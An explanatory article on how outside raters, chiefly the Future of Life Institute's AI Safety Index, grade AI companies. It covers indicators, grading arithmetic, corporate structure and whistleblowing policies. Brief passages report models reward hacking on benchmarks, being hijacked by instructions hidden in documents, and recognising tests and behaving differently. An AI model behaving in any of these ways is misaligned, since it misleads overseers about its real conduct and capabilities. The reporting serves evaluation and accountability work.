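# Safety ratings of AI companies: what they assess and how far they depend on interpretability

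## What is a safety rating of an AI company?

A safety rating of an AI company is a grade or score that an outsider gives it for how responsibly it handles the dangers of the systems it builds. Nonprofits, university researchers and, in one case, a single person publish the best-known ratings. The most prominent is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

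Most such ratings are what social scientists call composite indexes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers score something too broad to measure directly by breaking it into many small items they can check, called indicators, and combining the results. The United Nations ranks countries by living standards this way. One indicator might be whether a company discloses the size of its model, and another might be whether its whistleblowing policy is public. The AI Safety Index sorts its indicators into domains and gives each domain one grade. One known weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose the indicators, decide how much each one counts and settle what earns a point, and another team could reasonably choose differently. Another is that a company that knows the indicators can tailor its practices to them.

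### Rating a company and testing a model

A model is the trained network behind a product such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are far more common in AI than company ratings, and people easily confuse the two.

Suppose a company called Tarn Systems sells a chatbot that runs on its model Tarn-2. A research group gives Tarn-2 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model refuses 970, the best score in the group's table. A rater then assesses Tarn Systems itself and gives it a D, because the chief executive alone decides when a model goes on sale and the company has published nothing about what it would do if a model turned out to be able to help someone make a weapon. Departing employees also sign agreements not to criticise the company, and nobody outside it tested Tarn-2 before the launch.

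Both results can be right. The 97% describes one model's answers to one set of requests. If Tarn Systems replaces Tarn-2 six months later with a hastily trained Tarn-3, which refuses only 700 of the same requests, the old score is useless as a guide to the new product. The company's D still holds, because the same chief executive makes the same decision and nobody can stop it. A good grade doesn't guarantee a safe model either, because a well-governed company can release a model with a serious flaw that all its procedures missed.

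Test results for individual models are hard to turn into a rating of the company that made them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers 17 benchmarks from the safety startup Gray Swan. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time, among the worst results. Another measures how often instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on that test, at 2.3%. These results come from different models on different tests, and there is no obvious way to combine them into a rating of Google.

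Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that researchers should put more effort into measuring companies, and not only models, because companies make the decisions that shape the technology. A company rating can still include measurements of models. The Future of Life Institute, for example, uses benchmark results as indicators in a domain it calls Current Harms.

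### Structure and procedure

Some of the factors a rater examines are structural, meaning they are lasting features of the company, such as its legal form, its ownership and the powers of its board. For example, a rater may look at whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and at who has the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that it remained unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

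Procedural factors are things a company does, or promises to do, by rule. One is testing each new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Another is a whistleblowing process, which lets employees report safety concerns and requires the company to investigate them.

The distinction matters mainly because procedures are easier to undo than structure. A company can rewrite a policy quickly, whereas changing its legal form takes lawyers, shareholders and sometimes a regulator. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Structure can change too. Wan and colleagues count OpenAI's corporate status among the things that had changed dramatically in about a year.

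Some arrangements fall between structure and procedure. A safety committee with a binding veto is part of a company's structure. If the chief executive may ignore the committee, consulting it is closer to a procedure, and a fairly weak one. OpenAI's leadership can override the decisions of its Safety Advisory Group, and the Institute has recommended that OpenAI remove that power.

### Three kinds of evidence

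Most of what outsiders can gather about a company is documents and facts about its structure. The documents include its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. They also include system cards, the reports it publishes with new models on their abilities, tests and safeguards. Journalists and whistleblowers supply some of what companies leave out. For the July 2026 edition of its safety ratings, the Future of Life Institute also sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions, and five replied.

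Evidence of this kind is easy to collect, and readers can often check it, but the companies write most of it. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish companies that do little from those that disclose little. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, had the same problem when it gave xAI a score of 0 out of 5. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported the explanation from SaferAI's founder that xAI had published barely anything on the subject. The score is therefore a fair mark for disclosure but much weaker evidence about what xAI's engineers were doing.

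Behavioural evidence comes from giving a model inputs and studying its outputs. Its sources include benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Researchers can also run controlled trials to see whether people get further with a harmful task when a model helps them. These methods require only black-box access, meaning that the tester can query the model but not look inside it. Behavioural evidence is valuable to a rater because it can contradict a company's documents.

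Testing shows only how a model responds to the inputs that testers thought to try. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

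The remaining source of evidence is the model's internals. These are its weights, the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the numbers it computes from those weights each time it processes an input. Interpretability is research that explains or predicts a model's behaviour from its internals. Anyone who has a copy of a model can print out these numbers, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what patterns among them represent.

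For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a film review is favourable. She feeds it 100 favourable reviews and 100 hostile ones, and after each review she records the activations at one layer of the network, say 4,000 numbers. She averages the lists for each group and subtracts the hostile average from the favourable one. The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activations, running from hostile to favourable. To classify a new review with activations *a*, she multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *d* and adds up the products. She classes the review as favourable if the total is above a cut-off halfway between the totals for the two averages, and as hostile if it is below. If the method correctly sorts reviews not used to compute *d*, she has read a concept from the model's activations without looking at its output.

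She has not yet shown that the model uses the concept. To test whether it does, she can add *d* to the activations while the model is writing a review and see whether the text becomes more favourable. Safety researchers apply similar methods to concepts such as deception.

Work like this needs white-box access, the ability to inspect and alter a model's internals. Any group with enough computing power can do it on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders have this access to a closed model only if the developer grants it, so a rater who wanted evidence from the internals would depend on the company's cooperation or on the company's own account of what its researchers found.

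### Who publishes ratings, and why they began

The earliest of the current ratings is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford University announced on 18 October 2023. It scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said that companies in the field were becoming less transparent. OpenAI, for example, had recently published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The index uses "transparency" to mean what a company discloses. AI researchers sometimes use the same word for interpretability, but Bommasani and colleagues explicitly exclude that sense. Further editions followed in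 May 2024 and December 2025.

Researchers also compared companies' safety practices that month. On 27 October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of the most advanced models. Six leading companies released their own safety policies the same day at the government's request. In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the recommendations and found that the companies fell short. Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the review, later built a continuing scorecard called AI Lab Watch. He launched it on 30 April 2024 in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), as a one-person project with no funding or institutional backing. It listed actions that developers should take for safety and evaluated several developers against that list.

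In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). They pledged to develop safety frameworks, which gave raters a common type of document to assess. SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, covering six companies, of which Anthropic scored highest with 2.2 out of 5.

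The first AI Safety Index followed on 11 December 2024 and also covered six companies (Hardin, 2024, press release, *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*). The fourth edition is dated July 2026. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed it among recent projects and showed no winter edition.

None of these projects had anything official to rely on. Companies' commitments were voluntary, and each company wrote its policy in its own terms, so customers, journalists and legislators could not easily tell whether one developer was more careful than another. Shortly after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the industry, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments carried out assessments themselves. The Future of Life Institute adds that competition may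 reward profit over safety, and that public comparisons counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake.

California and New York have since passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union has introduced a code of practice for general-purpose models, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. The weakening of the pause pledges suggests that voluntary commitments can provide little protection. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting replacement in place.

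Ratings are therefore influential. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the grading panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), said that nothing the companies were doing gave a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that such a guarantee might be impossible for "giant black boxes" trained on vast quantities of data. A rater can read every policy a company has published and still not know what happens inside its models. Whether a rating needs evidence from inside the models depends on what the grade is supposed to establish.

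## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a grade?

The grades in the AI Safety Index are averages of expert opinion. Staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies, decide what to examine and collect the evidence. Outside reviewers then read the evidence and use their own judgment to assign letter grades, without a formula.

### Choosing companies and indicators

The Index covers companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek). DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but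 the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in very advanced AI.

A company that hasn't released a competitive model gets no grade. In July 2025 the Institute left out Safe Superintelligence for this reason, although it counted the company among those trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Index therefore doesn't cover companies that develop powerful systems entirely in private.

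The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Current Harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (4) covers the published policies on severe risks. Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or surpass people. Governance & Accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on AI laws.

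One criterion the Institute set in 2025 was that an indicator must have enough public evidence for reviewers to judge it. This is sensible, but it excludes any practice that every company keeps secret, even an important one.

Some of the Index's material comes from other raters. SaferAI devised the indicators for Safety Frameworks and supplied much of the evidence, although the Institute's reviewers do their own scoring. If SaferAI's and the Institute's ratings of a company's framework agree, that is therefore weaker confirmation than if the two had investigated separately. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, which it extends with newer papers and more companies.

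### Collecting the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from desk research. Staff read system cards, company policies, press reports, research papers, interviews with executives and testimony to governments, and they add benchmark results. They prefer a company's own documents to second-hand accounts.

The survey is supposed to fill gaps. The Institute emailed its 35 questions on 20 April 2026. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing, internal use of new models before release, and safety teams. For this edition, the Institute expanded the questions on outside testing to cover whether testers have financial or governance ties to the company they are testing.

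Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Meta had not answered either of the 2025 surveys. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the Index began. Not answering can lower a company's grade because the reviewers lose information that only the survey would have provided, and because answering is itself one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the reviewers their grading sheets the same day. The sheets run to about 85 pages. For each indicator, they give a definition, an explanation of why it matters, the relevant laws and a table with a column for each company. In the table on tests for biological and chemical weapons risk, for example, the columns for Anthropic and OpenAI contain long summaries of what each company tested and how. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral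 contain only "Not Mentioned". A reviewer can't tell whether DeepSeek ran no such tests or ran them and published nothing.

### From letters to a score

Seven reviewers, all volunteers according to the Institute, graded the July 2026 edition. Five are university researchers who work on AI: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise.

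For each of those domains, the reviewer gives every company a single grade from A+ to F. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A, or all nine could fail. Reviewers don't have to score the indicators individually, and the Institute doesn't tell them how much weight to give each one.

That freedom can change the grade considerably. For example, a company's safety framework might deserve a B for identifying risks, a B for analysing them, a D for its safeguards and a D for governance. A reviewer who weights the four equally would give it 2.0 points, a C. A second reviewer might agree on all the facts but think that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. If she gave safeguards and governance 80% of the weight, the score would be 1.4, a D+. A panellist for the July 2025 edition described weighting this domain in much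 the same way as the second reviewer.

The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to points. An A is worth 4.0 points, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The Institute averages the reviewers' points to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it contains. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within a domain, each of the four indicators in Existential Safety would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for less than 2%.

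These are the results for July 2026:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
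| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute's commentary doesn't always match its own table. The Institute describes OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in one passage, and in another it writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, although the highest grade in the table is a D+. The arithmetic makes it fairly clear that the table is more reliable.

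Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points. Their average is 2.55, but the company's published score is 2.66.

Each letter grade probably covers a range of scores starting at that letter's value, so a C+ covers every score from 2.3 up to just below 2.7. The Institute probably also averages the exact domain scores before converting anything to letters. It doesn't state these rules, but the published totals fit them. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+, even though it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B- than to the 2.3 of a C+. Similarly, xAI's 0.65 is just short of a D- and gets an F.

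Older editions support the inference, because they include the exact domain scores. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's 2.68 in Risk Assessment was a C+ and Anthropic's 3.18 was a B. In July 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, which average 2.64, the overall score that the Institute published. If the same rule held in July 2026, Anthropic's letter grades would be consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The published overall scores of all nine companies fall within the ranges calculated this way.

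Under the same rule, OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C because it is just below 2.3. The table and Axios's coverage also give a C. In December 2025 OpenAI scored 2.31, which was a C+, so a drop of only 0.03 lowered its grade.

A difference that small is probably not meaningful. If three reviewers grade a domain, the minimum in December 2025, and one of them raises a company from a C to a C+, the company's overall score rises by almost 0.02. With all seven reviewers grading, it rises by a little under 0.01. A slightly higher grade from one reviewer might therefore have restored OpenAI's C+ or put Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai. But one reviewer changing one domain grade could not close the gap between Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32.

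The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate the real margin of error. A domain score of 2.0 might come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, a C and an F. The score would be reliable if all three agreed, but such a wide spread would suggest that the evidence supports almost any grade.

### Comparing the editions

The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies in six domains and had seven reviewers. The Institute has since added companies and changed the indicators and panel each time. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+, in each of the three later editions.

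| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey replies | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
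| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The companies' actions clearly explain some of these changes. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta answered the survey, published a fuller safety framework and ran more tests. xAI stopped answering the survey, and reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

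Other grade changes may be due in large part to changes in method. In July 2025, lobbying on AI laws was one of five indicators in the governance domain, and the panel gave it significant weight. Reviewers credited Anthropic and Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, for supporting some regulation, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing it. By December, the Institute had moved this topic to the Information Sharing domain. Anthropic's governance grade then fell from A- to B- and xAI's from C- to D, while the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose.

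All five grades moved in the direction that the reshuffle alone would have moved them. The reshuffle can't explain all of the change, because Google DeepMind had also disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy by then. Still, a reader who saw only the letter grades could easily conclude that Anthropic had become much less accountable in five months.

OpenAI's score for Current Harms fell even more sharply over the same period, from 3.0 to 1.77. For December 2025, the Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack because it could not repeat them on newer models, and it introduced a different set of benchmarks. Reviewers had praised OpenAI in July for making its models more robust, so some of the fall may reflect the choice of tests. The Institute changed this domain again in 2026, adding indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Meta's grade in the domain fell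 from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which the older indicators barely covered.

DeepSeek has the strangest record, failing in July 2025, rising to a D in December and failing again in July 2026. Its Risk Assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 in the second half of 2025, although in December the Institute was still advising it to start publishing system cards and basic model evaluations. Its practices may have changed a little, but the panel had also changed, with Li and Zeng joining for the December edition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left by July 2026, when Trager joined. The December edition was also the first to give reviewers structured notes on Chinese regulation for every domain.

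### The treatment of Chinese companies

In July 2025 the Institute described its method as "rather Western-centric". The Index rewarded companies for regulating themselves and for publishing what they did, which are both less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already had rules for generative AI, so its companies had less reason to write voluntary policies. The Institute also acknowledged that language barriers might have affected its reading of non-English sources.

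It responded by adding the notes, which explain what Chinese rules require and how strongly each type of rule binds a company. National laws matter most. They can require services to pass a security assessment before launch, and penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Local rules mostly offer incentives such as subsidies. Technical standards are voluntary on paper, but regulators use some of them to decide whether a company has obeyed a binding rule. Even draft rules can change what companies do, because they show what regulators are likely to demand next.

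This information helps reviewers interpret the lack of a public commitment. An American company that hasn't publicly promised to label AI-generated images may have no labelling policy, whereas a Chinese company that hasn't made that promise may be following a national law that requires labels. In December 2025, reviewers commended Chinese companies for this kind of compliance.

But the notes can't help where Chinese law has few relevant rules. For Risk Assessment, the Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most severe risks from advanced AI. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but its rule doesn't apply to the models of the three Chinese companies in the Index, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang. All three companies got an F in Risk Assessment in July 2026.

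The notes describe what the law requires, but a reviewer still has to guess how thoroughly a particular company complies. The Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than safety leadership by the companies. Giving them credit for obeying the law is reasonable if the aim is to judge how much protection the public gets, but not if it is to judge how carefully a company behaves when nobody forces it to. The Institute leaves the choice of aim to its reviewers, who may well have chosen differently from one another.

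On balance the notes make the comparison somewhat fairer, because reviewers are less likely to mistake a different legal system for negligence. But the main disadvantage remains that most indicators depend on published documents. Since July 2025 the Institute has also given reviewers summaries of the European code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, so Western companies now get similar treatment.

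Mistral has raised a different objection, that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, since reviewers in July 2025 criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing their weights, which lets people train the safeguards out of a model. The reviewers also recognised that running a model on one's own computers is good for privacy. But open release doesn't explain most of Mistral's failing grades, because a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no reply.

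### What the reviewers cannot see

The Institute takes companies' official reports on trust, and it has to leave some practices out altogether. It gives the example of how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft. Companies rarely disclose this spending, though it is important for safety because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

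The Institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute because a company could carefully test whether its model can break into other people's computers while leaving its own computers badly protected, and the grading sheets would contain evidence only of the testing.

The Institute concedes that it may also undervalue safety culture, such as whether engineers feel free to delay a launch, because it focuses on practices it can observe and document. It also thinks the Current Harms domain probably understates the damage AI does, since benchmarks don't capture harms to users such as psychosis, self-harm or the loss of independent thinking. These omissions may make the grade too low for a company with excellent security and a cautious culture, or too high for one whose careful documents hide poor practice.

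### A campaigner as grader

The Institute is also a campaigning organisation. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the Index beside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is now whether a company has endorsed that statement.

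This is hard to defend as a measure of disclosure. A company could publish everything about its models and still lose credit because it disagrees with the Institute about policy. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, going from no marks to full marks on this one would raise the overall score by only about 0.07 points. That is still more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+ in July 2026.

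The main safeguard is that five outside professors decide the grades. The Institute says it picks reviewers who have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they receive, so a company that thinks the panel has treated it unfairly can cite the specific evidence it disputes.

The protection is incomplete, because the Institute also chooses the reviewers, writes the indicators and assembles the evidence. The reviewers may also not be neutral about AI, even though they are independent of the companies. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Revanur's organisation campaigns for regulation. People who worry about AI are likely to know the subject well, and their concern doesn't make their grades wrong. But it may make them stricter than other experts, particularly in Existential Safety, where the grade depends heavily on how much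 danger the reviewer expects from future systems. Nobody outside the Institute can check this, because individual grades are confidential.

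## Which features of a company's structure and openness are scored?

Two of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, concern the company more than its models. One of the four governance indicators is about company structure, and the other three are about whistleblowing. The Index separately grades the risk-management roles that a company sets out in its safety framework.

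### Who controls the company

The structure indicator covers legal form, ownership and directors' duties. The Future of Life Institute includes it because directors of an ordinary for-profit company may be legally required to put shareholders' returns first, even when the company's work endangers other people. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose, which its directors must take into account. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it means to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose.

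Directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance profit against the company's purpose, may give up profit for safety but don't have to. Suppose a board learns that three more months of safety testing would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors can approve the delay and defend it by pointing to the company's purpose, or refuse on the grounds that falling behind would hand the market to less careful rivals.

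Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust would gain the power to choose and remove directors in steps, as time passed and the company raised more money, and would control a majority of the board within four years. According to the prospectus, the Trust has a single special share that carries this power.

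The trustees could therefore replace directors who ignored a serious danger. But they don't run the company, and Anthropic describes their role as selecting directors and advising the board and management. To stop executives from releasing a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the board or change its membership before the release.

A company whose members are the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Each founder will also have 1.6% of the votes through personal shares, Financial Express reported, so the seven together would control about 61%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

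The founders' control can lapse. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then redeems the special share without payment.

The Index's reviewers didn't have this prospectus when they gave Anthropic a B for governance in July 2026. The Institute had reused its description of Anthropic's structure from the summer 2025 edition. In it, the Institute noted that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the arrangement, but didn't say who held those votes.

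OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI.

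The Institute tells reviewers that the Foundation is in control but doesn't list the voting rights behind that control, so reviewers would struggle to judge how quickly the Foundation could overrule an executive. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held equity in OpenAI Group worth about $130 billion. A long halt to releases would probably reduce the value of that stake, and so the money available for the $25 billion of work on health and AI resilience that the Foundation has promised. This gives the Foundation a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

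xAI gave up its legal commitment after about a year. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation that April, with the purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it quietly ended that status, yet it was still claiming the status in court a year later. In February 2026 SpaceX confirmed that it had acquired xAI. Even while it lasted, the status can't have constrained xAI much, because almost any useful product could satisfy a purpose that broad.

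For the other six companies, the Institute's entry is little more than the words "For-profit company". It gives reviewers no information about who controls the votes or who could dismiss the chief executive, though this information matters as much at Meta as at Anthropic.

### Does legal form change decisions?

OpenAI's abandoned restructuring plan is the best evidence that a company's legal structure matters. Because a nonprofit with a legally binding mission controlled the company, critics had grounds to ask state officials to intervene, and the plan changed. They would have had much weaker grounds if Meta had reorganised itself.

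But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the four companies that weakened their pledges to pause development, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no comparable structure. Anthropic has the best governance grade in the Index, but in February 2026 it replaced binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

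Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It is hard to credit the company's legal form for the refusal, since the same founders might have made the same choice at an ordinary company. The Institute's grading sheets mention no case in which the Trust removed a director or blocked a decision.

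Legal form probably matters most in a crisis, when somebody with the power to dismiss executives disagrees with them. It seems to have little effect on everyday decisions, where the people who interpret the mission are also under commercial pressure. Raters should therefore give a company more credit for letting people with no financial stake dismiss its executives than for being registered as a "public benefit corporation".

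### Whistleblowing policies

Employees are often the first to see that a model is behaving strangely or that a manager has skipped a test. The Index has separate indicators for how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

The Institute uses three tiers to rate how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes: nothing, fragments or the full policy. Within the top tier, it also looks for whether outsiders can read every detail, without references to internal documents, and whether the company publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and what happened next. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual figures on whistleblowing.

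Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its safety framework, but its broader policy on violations of law and company rules is internal. Google, Meta and Alibaba describe some of their arrangements in public codes of conduct. xAI and Mistral say their employees have protections or a policy but haven't published one. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published nothing about whistleblowing.

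The Institute scores the quality of each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 sub-indicators in five groups. It drew most of them from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002:2021), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers. Eight concern reporting channels and who may use them, seven concern protection from retaliation, five concern investigations, and five concern how the company checks that the system works. The last four are specific to AI. For example, a policy earns points if it protects someone who reports that the company deceived an outside evaluator or broke its own safety framework.

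| Company | Reporting channels | Protection | Investigations | Checks on the system | AI-specific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
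| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The leading companies are good at inviting reports but much weaker at following up on them. Only OpenAI gets full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. No company scored any points for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends, or for having an outsider certify the system. OpenAI loses points on the AI-specific items partly because its policy doesn't explicitly cover misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public.

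The overall scores appear to be averages of the five group scores, so each AI-specific item counts for 5% and each item on reporting channels for 2.5%. Google DeepMind has full marks on all four AI-specific items, but its published score for that group is 9, so either the group score or one of the four marks must be wrong. The order of the top three isn't reliable, because a group score of 10 would raise Google DeepMind's overall score to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. The published totals for xAI and Mistral don't quite match their marks either.

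### Why the track record counts separately

Meta's 4.7 is respectable by industry standards. The company gets full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, protecting people who report in good faith and training its staff. But it scores zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise the company, can't be used to stop them reporting safety concerns.

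Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows why that gap matters. She was a director of global public policy at Facebook and wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta claimed she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving, and an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

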